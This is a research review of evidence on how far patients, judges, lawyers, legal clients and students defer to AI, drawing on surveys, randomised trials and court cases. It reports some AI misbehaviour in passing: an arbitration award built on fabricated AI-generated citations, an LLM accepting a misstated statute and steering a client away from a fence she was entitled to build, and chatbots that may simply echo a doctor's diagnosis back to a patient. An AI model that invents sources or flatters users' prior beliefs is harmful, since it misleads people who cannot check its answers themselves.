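Unlike doctors, patients usually can't check an AI system's diagnosis against their own knowledge, so if a doctor and a chatbot disagree, they have to decide whom to believe. Most Americans rate doctors as more accurate than AI, and most of those who ask AI about their health also see a doctor. But people's opinion of AI in medicine poorly predicts whether they use it, and there is little evidence on what patients do when AI contradicts their doctor.

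### What Americans say and what they do

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults, conducted in October 2025. At least sometimes, 85% of adults got health information from doctors and other health professionals, and 22% got it from chatbots. Of those who got health information from professionals, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 18% of those who got it from chatbots. Users rated the two sources almost equally on convenience (49% and 48%).

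The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May 2026 that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% of adults use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms. Among chatbot users, the share is 50%, according to detailed results from the same survey of 3,488 people (Pew Research Center, 2026). The survey also found that 34% of all adults use chatbots for at least one of the eight health-related reasons Pew asked about.

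In one early 2026 poll, people's stated trust in AI matched their use of it. KFF (2026) found that 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of adults who had not. A single poll can't show whether trust leads people to use AI or using it leads them to trust it.

People's general opinions about AI in medicine match their behaviour less closely. In June 2026, Pew asked adults whether using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment would make patients' health better or worse. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the answers, and Kikuchi and colleagues report chatbot use from the same survey.

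| Group | Expect better health | Expect worse health | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 36% | 34% |
| Under 30 | 31% | 45% | 44% |
| 65 and over | 42% | 26% | 17% |
| Upper income | 55% | 26% | 48% |
| Lower income | 25% | 41% | 28% |

Adults under 30 are more pessimistic about AI than those over 65, yet they are more than twice as likely to ask a chatbot about their health. Across income groups, however, more favorable opinions of AI go with more use. Kikuchi and colleagues also found that 60% of adults who were mainly excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were mainly concerned.

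The age gap exists partly because younger people use chatbots more for everything, and partly because they have less access to doctors. Some people turn to AI because they can't get an appointment, rather than choosing it over a doctor. Among people who had used AI for health advice, KFF found that 38% of those under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

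People may also object less to AI when they are the ones using it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can decide how much of the answer to believe, but a patient has less control over what her doctor does with AI. Yam and colleagues report that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI being part of their own diagnosis and treatment, and 30% are comfortable. This difference in control might explain why openness to AI in medical care has fallen while chatbot use has risen. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% of Americans were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*, 2026).

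### Skipped visits

In a survey by Gallup and the non-profit West Health, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health advice said it had led them to skip a doctor's visit in the past 30 days. West Health estimates that this represents about 14 million people, or roughly one in 20 American adults. Most of the recent users (84%) still saw a health professional.

The 14% is the closest these surveys come to measuring deference, but it depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without the AI information. The West Health-Gallup question, published as *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, covers visits that people would otherwise have made. Some of them might have stayed home anyway.

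Skipping a visit can be the right choice, such as when a chatbot correctly tells someone that a cold will pass. The person also hasn't rejected a doctor's judgement, because no doctor has given one. AI can also send people to a doctor when they would otherwise have waited, but the question doesn't cover these cases.

KFF's figures are weaker evidence that patients believe AI over their doctors, although they look more alarming. Of the adults who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% said they later followed up with a health professional, so about 42% did not. Many of those who did not may have asked about things that didn't require a doctor, such as what a word on a lab report meant.

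### When people know the source

Researchers can test belief more directly by controlling what people read and who they think wrote it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice. They told some participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse, others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT.

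In one conversation, the patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and in another, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. They were also slightly more inclined to say that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice (3.36 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.22 for ChatGPT's and 3.20 for the AI nurse's).

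Participants judged advice about as much by whether it matched common sense as by who gave it. Some read that the patient with chest discomfort should seek emergency care, and others read that the cause was probably acid reflux. Landrum and colleagues wrote the second kind of advice to be surprising but accurate. Across both conversations, participants rated the credibility of surprising advice at 3.12 on average, and that of expected advice at 3.46. The gap was wider for chest discomfort than for eggs, and it did not depend reliably on the source.

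This is a bad sign for calibrated deference, because patients need an expert most when the right answer is one they wouldn't have guessed, and participants discounted those answers.

Landrum and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed, for example, that home remedies are often better than a doctor's prescriptions. The more sceptical people were of medicine, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Scepticism did not correlate with how competent they thought ChatGPT was. Participants' views of doctors therefore don't explain most of their preference for the human. The human in this experiment was a nurse, so a doctor might have had a bigger advantage.

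Patients also think less of doctors who use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| What the advertisement mentioned | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to book (1–5) |
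|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The effects were fairly small, and an advertisement that mentions AI may make it seem more central to a doctor's work than it is. Still, even AI for paperwork made people less willing to book. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of adults think it is extremely or very important that a doctor tells them about using AI, but this disclosure may lower patients' trust in the doctor.

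### When the source is hidden

If people don't know who wrote an answer, their preference for the human disappears or even reverses. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 medical questions from HealthTap, an online forum where registered doctors answer the public. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, and four physicians judged the accuracy of its answers. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 participants each.

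In the first, participants tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, participants rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
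| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the more accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers as about the same as the doctors'. The differences in how willing participants were to follow the advice could be due to chance.

This comparison put doctors at a disadvantage. Their forum answers were short, some were curt and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. A doctor in a consulting room can examine the patient, ask questions and explain again. The experiment shows that people like AI's answers at least as much as doctors' forum posts, but it is weak evidence of how they would compare AI with their own doctor.

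The less accurate AI answers may not have been very bad, either. An answer fell into that group if three of the four physicians judged it "maybe" accurate and the fourth judged it accurate. These physicians also appear to have known that AI wrote the answers. When six other physicians rated AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly overall. The participants may have been less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

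Landrum and colleagues' results and Shekar and colleagues' results are compatible because the label and the writing have separate effects. Landrum and colleagues varied the label and found that people rate advice lower when they think it comes from AI. Shekar and colleagues hid the label, so people had only the writing to judge, and they rated the AI answers higher. The two effects were similar in size. AI labels lowered credibility ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the more accurate AI answers scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of trustworthiness. These figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when someone sees both the label and the writing.

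In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labeled answers as coming from a doctor, AI or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the true source. The labels made little difference to most ratings, but participants trusted the more accurate AI answers most when they thought a doctor had written them.

People who use ChatGPT know that its answers come from AI, but patients who get a message from their doctor's office may not know whether AI drafted it. Pew Research Center found that 46% of adults were unsure whether a health professional had ever used AI in their care. If AI drafts a doctor's messages and nobody tells the patients, they may be especially likely to believe the messages, including any mistakes the doctor missed, because the messages combine AI's clear writing with the doctor's name.

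### When the doctor and the AI disagree

None of these experiments made people choose between a doctor's diagnosis and an AI system's. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026), Ding interviewed 48 Chinese adults, most of them under 26, who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice. They reported few disagreements between AI and their doctors, and they rarely sided with AI when the two disagreed. Most asked the doctor to explain, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the explanation, or went to another doctor. Ding and Wang don't say how many people did each.

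One interviewee had a radiating pain, and AI gave shingles as a possible cause. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor, but only after the second doctor had backed the AI's suggestion.

AI can also change treatment without open disagreement between patient and doctor. Another interviewee had severe tooth pain at night, and AI suggested that irrigation (rinsing out the infected area) might help. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of this and asked whether they could try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. A study that counted only patients who rejected their doctor's advice would leave out this case.

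Many interviewees hid their use of AI from their doctors because they feared seeming distrustful. Those who mentioned it generally said that the doctor responded well and explained more. When patients hide their use of AI, their doctors may not know to correct a chatbot's mistakes.

Ding and Wang surveyed 546 Chinese adults. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their trust in health information from doctors at 3.82, from AI chatbots at 3.66 and from search engines at 3.26. People who thought more highly of AI's explanations also tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). Ding and Wang suggest that AI strengthens trust in doctors by agreeing with their diagnoses and explaining them in plainer language.

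That may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. It accepted only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, so it excluded anyone who had stopped going because of AI. All of its main measures were positively correlated, as they would be if some people simply rate everything higher. It also didn't ask what people did when AI and a doctor disagreed.

Even when AI raises a patient's trust in a doctor, the extra trust may be undeserved. If she tells a chatbot her doctor's diagnosis and asks whether it is right, the chatbot may only repeat the diagnosis, as Amoei and colleagues' analysis of clinicians suggests.

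### Getting the right answer out of a chatbot

A patient who is ready to believe a chatbot still has to describe her symptoms well and recognise the right answer in its reply. In 2025, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

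| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either question. The participants' answers left out much of the information the models had about the conditions.

Distrust is only one possible reason. Some participants left out important symptoms, so the model had less information than when it was given the whole scenario. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it often mentioned wrong ones too, and participants had to choose among them. Participants did not record an answer before the chat, so the trial can't show how often the chatbot corrected a wrong first guess or replaced a right one. The physicians who gained little from GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial may have had similar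 trouble getting its best answer.

Newer models may ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, so the gap may have narrowed since 2024. But the trial shows why a chatbot's score on medical questions is a poor measure of how much it helps patients.

User satisfaction isn't a good measure either. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but they may not know whether it was right. KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell true AI information from false, but neither Pew nor KFF tested whether users could.

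### What patients do is mostly unrecorded

None of this research observed real patients choosing between a doctor's diagnosis and a chatbot's. The surveys and interviews rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, and the participants in the experiments were not ill. Gallup's figure shows that some people skipped visits, but not whether they got worse, got better or avoided an unnecessary trip.

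A better study would ask people with new symptoms to write down their own guess at the cause and save what a chatbot told them. If they then saw a doctor, researchers would record the doctor's diagnosis, and independent physicians would judge which of the three was right. Prescription and clinic records would show whether the patient took the medicine, went back or saw someone else. Researchers would have to recruit people who had not yet decided whether to see a doctor, or they would miss those who stayed at home.

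Such a study would need many participants. If 2,000 of them saw a doctor and one in ten got a different diagnosis from the chatbot, there would be 200 conflicts. If the doctor was right in 120 of these, the chatbot in 60 and neither in 20, researchers would have only 80 cases that show whether patients follow a doctor who is wrong. Writing down both diagnoses might also make patients think harder about the choice than they normally would. With patients' consent, researchers could avoid this by matching ordinary chatbot conversations to medical records.

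## Do judges, lawyers and clients defer to AI?

Courts record their decisions, so researchers have been able to compare what judges did with what an algorithm recommended in thousands of real cases. They found that judges often go against statistical risk scores. Researchers have less evidence about LLMs, which judges and lawyers now use for research and drafting, and some people consult instead of a lawyer.

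### Risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. Some courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Most risk scores come from simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, uses nine factors, including age and criminal history.

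Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk-scoring tools in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that judges often override the tools, which have had modest effects at most. They find no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing shrank over time, whereas it would have grown if judges had come to rely on them more.

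Judges may lose little by overriding these scores, because the scores aren't very accurate. According to an earlier review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, if one defendant went on to miss court or reoffend and another did not, pretrial tools would give the first the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But judges make mistakes too. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex algorithm on past bail cases and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Courts rarely use such algorithms, so these figures don't show that judges should defer to the scores they receive.

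### A bail trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation that the judge either require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw this recommendation.

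| PSA recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing it | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge made the same decision as the PSA in about 75% of cases after seeing its recommendation, and in 70% of cases when the recommendation was hidden, so most of the agreement was not deference. Seeing the recommendation changed the decision in only about one in five of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed, assuming that it never led the judge away from the PSA's recommendation.

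It is hard to tell whether these changes were improvements, because when someone has to post bail, nobody learns how they would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would miss court or reoffend if released on a signature bond. If fewer people released on signature bonds missed court or reoffended in one group, the judge must have required bail from more of the people who would have done so.

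Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with and without the PSA. Because no court let the PSA decide alone, they could only estimate a range for how its decisions would compare with the judge's. But the PSA alone would clearly have required bail from more people who didn't need it. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge without it required bail in 25%. It did not clearly identify more of the people who went on to miss court or reoffend.

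The researchers also gave Llama 3, an LLM Meta released in 2024, the same facts about each person and asked it to decide. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. A newer model might do better, but it still wouldn't have any information the judge learned in the courtroom that wasn't among the PSA's inputs.

These results come from interim data and depend on what counts as a mistake. The researchers treated bail as correct if the person would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. Someone who thinks a missed court date is much worse than an unnecessary bail payment might still prefer the PSA, although the researchers found no clear advantage for it at any trade-off they tested.

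### When overriding a score helps

When the judge in Wisconsin overrode the PSA, the decision mostly spared people unnecessary bail. But seeing the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge better at choosing which ones to reject.

Judges elsewhere differed in how well they overrode a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants if the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

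This pattern fits the total evidence view, which holds that a person should override a more accurate source only for good reasons that the source did not consider. Both groups of judges used information beyond the score, but only one group chose information that helped. The explanation is tentative because there were so few judges.

Judges can also override a risk score because of their values or biases, rather than because they disagree with its prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were more lenient towards young defendants than the score recommended, and harsher towards Black defendants. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. The harsher treatment of Black defendants is more difficult to justify, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that it may reflect racial bias.

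### Judges with an LLM assistant

Judges who resist risk scores may still defer to LLMs. A risk score gives judges a number to weigh against their own impression of a defendant, while an LLM can answer a legal question that a judge can't, or write paragraphs that a judge can put into a ruling unchanged.

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and cites them in footnotes the judge can open.

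The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

The training in JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. It taught judges to check the model's sources and warned them against asking open legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, because LLMs are especially likely to invent answers to these. After 40 weeks, judges with this training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those who had JudgeGPT but took the general course had sent fewer than 50.

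Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to do more of the judging, for example by assessing which decision was right or writing an order with little guidance.

The prompts in the last group are the study's closest evidence of deference. But a judge who asks for a decision may reject it or only want to compare it with her own. Another may ask only for an explanation of a statute and defer to it completely because she has no view of her own. To measure deference, the researchers would have needed to know what the judges thought before they asked and whether they used the answers in their rulings.

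Training led judges to use AI more for summarising and improving text and less for open legal questions. This may reduce the harm from deference even if judges are no better at spotting mistakes. A judge can check a summary against a document she already has, whereas checking an answer to an open question may mean repeating the research.

### More cases resolved

The court records list case totals by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges assigned to the first JudgeGPT course, in March 2024. They estimated that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have if none of its judges had been assigned.

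This estimate may be too high. If the 20% of judges who had training produced the whole increase, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases. That is a large effect for a tool they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. The comparison also covers only one year after the training began.

Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate, for a similar increase in the share of trained judges. The drop was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. Still, the result offers some reassurance that judges were not rushing through cases and prompting many more appeals.

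But appeal rates are a weak measure of whether decisions are correct. Losing parties may accept a wrong decision because an appeal costs too much or they don't notice the mistake. They may also appeal a correct one. A better measure is how often higher courts reverse the decisions, but the researchers expect it may take several years to find out.

An LLM could also make losing parties less likely to appeal wrong decisions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and losing parties appeal 11% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, for a total of 20 appeals. An LLM then raises the number of wrong decisions to 110 but makes the written reasons more persuasive, so losing parties appeal only 10% of the wrong decisions and still 1% of the right ones. There would be 19.9 appeals, slightly fewer than before, even though 10% more decisions were wrong.

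Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training period. The model rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and training, and 42% of the time for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The comparison covered clarity, facts and legal reasoning, so it suggests that rulings by judges with JudgeGPT were at least no worse written, but it doesn't show whether they reached the right result.

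### Judges in the United States

American federal judges are using LLMs without a comparable trial. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, 112 of whom replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The list included general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and specialised legal tools, which the judges were more likely to use.

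Legal research was the most common use of AI, by judges (30%) and by others in their chambers (39.8%). A judge may therefore rely on AI without knowing it if a clerk's memo includes a chatbot's answer. About 20% of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, another 17.6% discouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half (45.5%) said their court administration provided no AI training.

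Random sampling makes this survey more informative than one open to anybody, but only 22% of the judges replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured use rather than deference, so it doesn't show how many judges check the research they receive.

### Lawyers

Researchers have run fewer tests with planted errors on lawyers than on doctors. Most of the available experiments measure whether AI makes legal work faster or better.

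In Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues' *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), 206 law students read legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, to find particular information in each complaint and judge its quality. Some saw passages highlighted by AI, some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw both, and the rest had no AI help. Highlighting cut their time by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality. Summaries alone made no difference to speed or quality, and students who saw both were slower than those who saw only highlighting.

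Highlighting could lead students to make errors of omission by skipping important passages that the AI left unmarked. The steady quality suggests this was not a serious problem with these complaints and this AI model. The result does not show what students would do if the highlighting were wrong. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the system highlighted the words that had most influenced its summary, the average time per complaint fell from 148 to 83 seconds, and the employees said they trusted the summaries more. They may have checked more efficiently or just checked less. Researchers could find out by planting mistakes in some summaries and counting how many the employees caught with and without highlighting.

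Legal professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). The finding is about arbitration, where the two sides of a dispute take it to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Experience may create trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Trust that comes from experience is justified only if users find out when the AI is wrong.

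### Clients

Clients, like patients, usually can't tell whether the advice they get is right. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people in the UK would be more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM or from lawyers. Both ChatGPT-4o and specialist lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, which were based on real questions from an online forum.

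In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the LLM and nine from lawyers, and half of the participants were told who had written each answer. In a second experiment, none of the 78 participants were told. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

| Experiment | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
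| Second, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| First, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants were more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant when the source was shown. As in the medical experiments, people liked the AI's writing but favored it less when they knew who had written what. Knowing the source did not make participants prefer the lawyers, whereas Landrum and colleagues found that Americans rated health advice as more credible if they thought a nurse had given it.

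There was only weak statistical evidence that revealing the source mattered. In a third experiment, 110 people also told the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance. Some participants who weren't told the source may therefore have suspected that an LLM wrote the advice and preferred it anyway.

The ratings and people's ability to recognise an LLM don't show which advice was better. In one question, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The LLM accepted this citation and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer thought the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 instead, and explained the offence and possible fine under that act.

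In another question, a council had rejected someone's plans for a coloured metal fence. The LLM advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, unless it is in a protected area or the property is a listed building. A client who followed the LLM's advice might have given up a fence she was entitled to build, without learning she had another option.

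The lawyers in the experiment answered in writing, without payment, and could not ask questions. A paying client could have asked what an unfamiliar term meant or told the lawyer whether the house was in a conservation area. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written advice than about whether people would choose a chatbot over their own lawyer. Participants also had nothing to lose by following bad advice.

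### Whether human review makes a decision seem fair

People rarely choose whether a judge uses AI, but they can object to the result, and they may be more likely to accept a decision if they think the process was fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people saw proceedings led by an AI judge as less fair than those led by a human judge. The paper calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap".

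Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether human review could close that gap. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

On average, human review eliminated the gap, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues' *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment, also found that people rated decisions by AI alone as less fair than human ones, but rated joint decisions by a human and AI about the same as human ones.

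Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human involvement makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Their results suggest that public opinion will not pressure courts to review AI recommendations carefully, since people see a quick review as about as fair as a thorough one. Patients may care more about how the human expert is involved. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, an AI system's suggested diagnosis did not reduce trust in an eye doctor if she had examined the images first.

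People can consider a process fair without deferring to its outcome. For example, someone may think a hearing was fair and still believe the judge got the decision wrong. These experiments also used imagined cases, and a person facing prison might care more about how long the judge spent on the file.

### Arbitration drafted by AI

Arbitration has gone further than the courts in letting AI draft decisions. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the association trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases.

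*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works. Both sides must agree to use the AI. They submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if needed and issues it. A month before the launch, the American Arbitration Association (2025) put the savings at more than 35% of the cost and 20–25% of the time.

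Having the parties check the summary is a useful safeguard, because they know their own arguments and have good reason to correct mistakes. But they don't check the legal reasoning until the award is final. Until then, only the human arbitrator checks it, and the arbitrator sees the AI's conclusion before deciding, as the radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

If arbitrators rarely change the outcome in the drafts, the drafts may be good or the arbitrators may be deferring to them. The association could find out by having some arbitrators decide a sample of cases before seeing the draft, then counting how often they changed their decision after seeing it. It could also ask other arbitrators to judge which decision was better, without telling them where each came from.

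A Canadian case shows what can happen when the parties have not agreed to let AI do this work. In August 2025, an arbitrator dismissed a Quebec care provider's claim for about $1.2 million from the public health service because the provider had missed a deadline. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the decision cited three court cases, an article and an arbitral award, none of which existed.

In April 2026, the court annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

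In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to AI, when the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen. Under Quebec law, the court could not have overturned the award simply because the arbitrator misread the law. The judge also rejected the argument that enforcing the notice deadline was contrary to public policy, since a higher court had already upheld a similar requirement.

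As another argument for requiring arbitrators to write their own reasons, the court quoted an earlier ruling that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who starts with a finished draft may lose that chance to catch a mistake.

This requirement conflicts with the view that people should defer to the more accurate source. The Quebec court's reasoning would rule out adopting even a very accurate AI system's decision unless the parties had agreed to it. The American Arbitration Association's process, in which both sides consent to an AI draft, may be easier to defend because the court relied heavily on the parties' right to choose their own procedure.

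The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It accepted that they may use research assistants, clerks and help with translation, provided they remain responsible for the reasons. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part. But minor help is hard to distinguish from delegation. One arbitrator might ask an LLM for the strongest argument on each side, rule for the side whose argument she finds more convincing, and write every word of the award herself. Another might decide the case alone and have an LLM write the award. The first arbitrator might have deferred to AI more, even though the second's award would contain more AI text.

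The invented sources made the Quebec award easy to challenge. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in an award without such obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who checked every line of a good AI draft could issue the same award as one who merely signed it, so the text alone can't show how much either relied on AI. Saved drafts and chat logs would show more, but arbitrators have to keep their deliberations secret.

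## Do students and teachers defer to AI?

Students defer to teachers so that they can learn to judge for themselves, whereas patients and legal clients can follow expert advice without learning medicine or law. A student who accepts a right answer can therefore be making a mistake if they needed to work it out themselves.

### Practising with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards students' grades.

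The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

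| Group | Average practice mark | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The marks for each AI group are the first group's average plus the estimated effect of its chatbot. GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and did not significantly change exam marks.

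When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam marks. If faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have lost the most marks on exam problems that resembled the practice problems where GPT Base had reasoned badly. The researchers found no evidence of this. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered students' marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students' most common message to GPT Base was just a request for the answer, and most of them were apparently copying.

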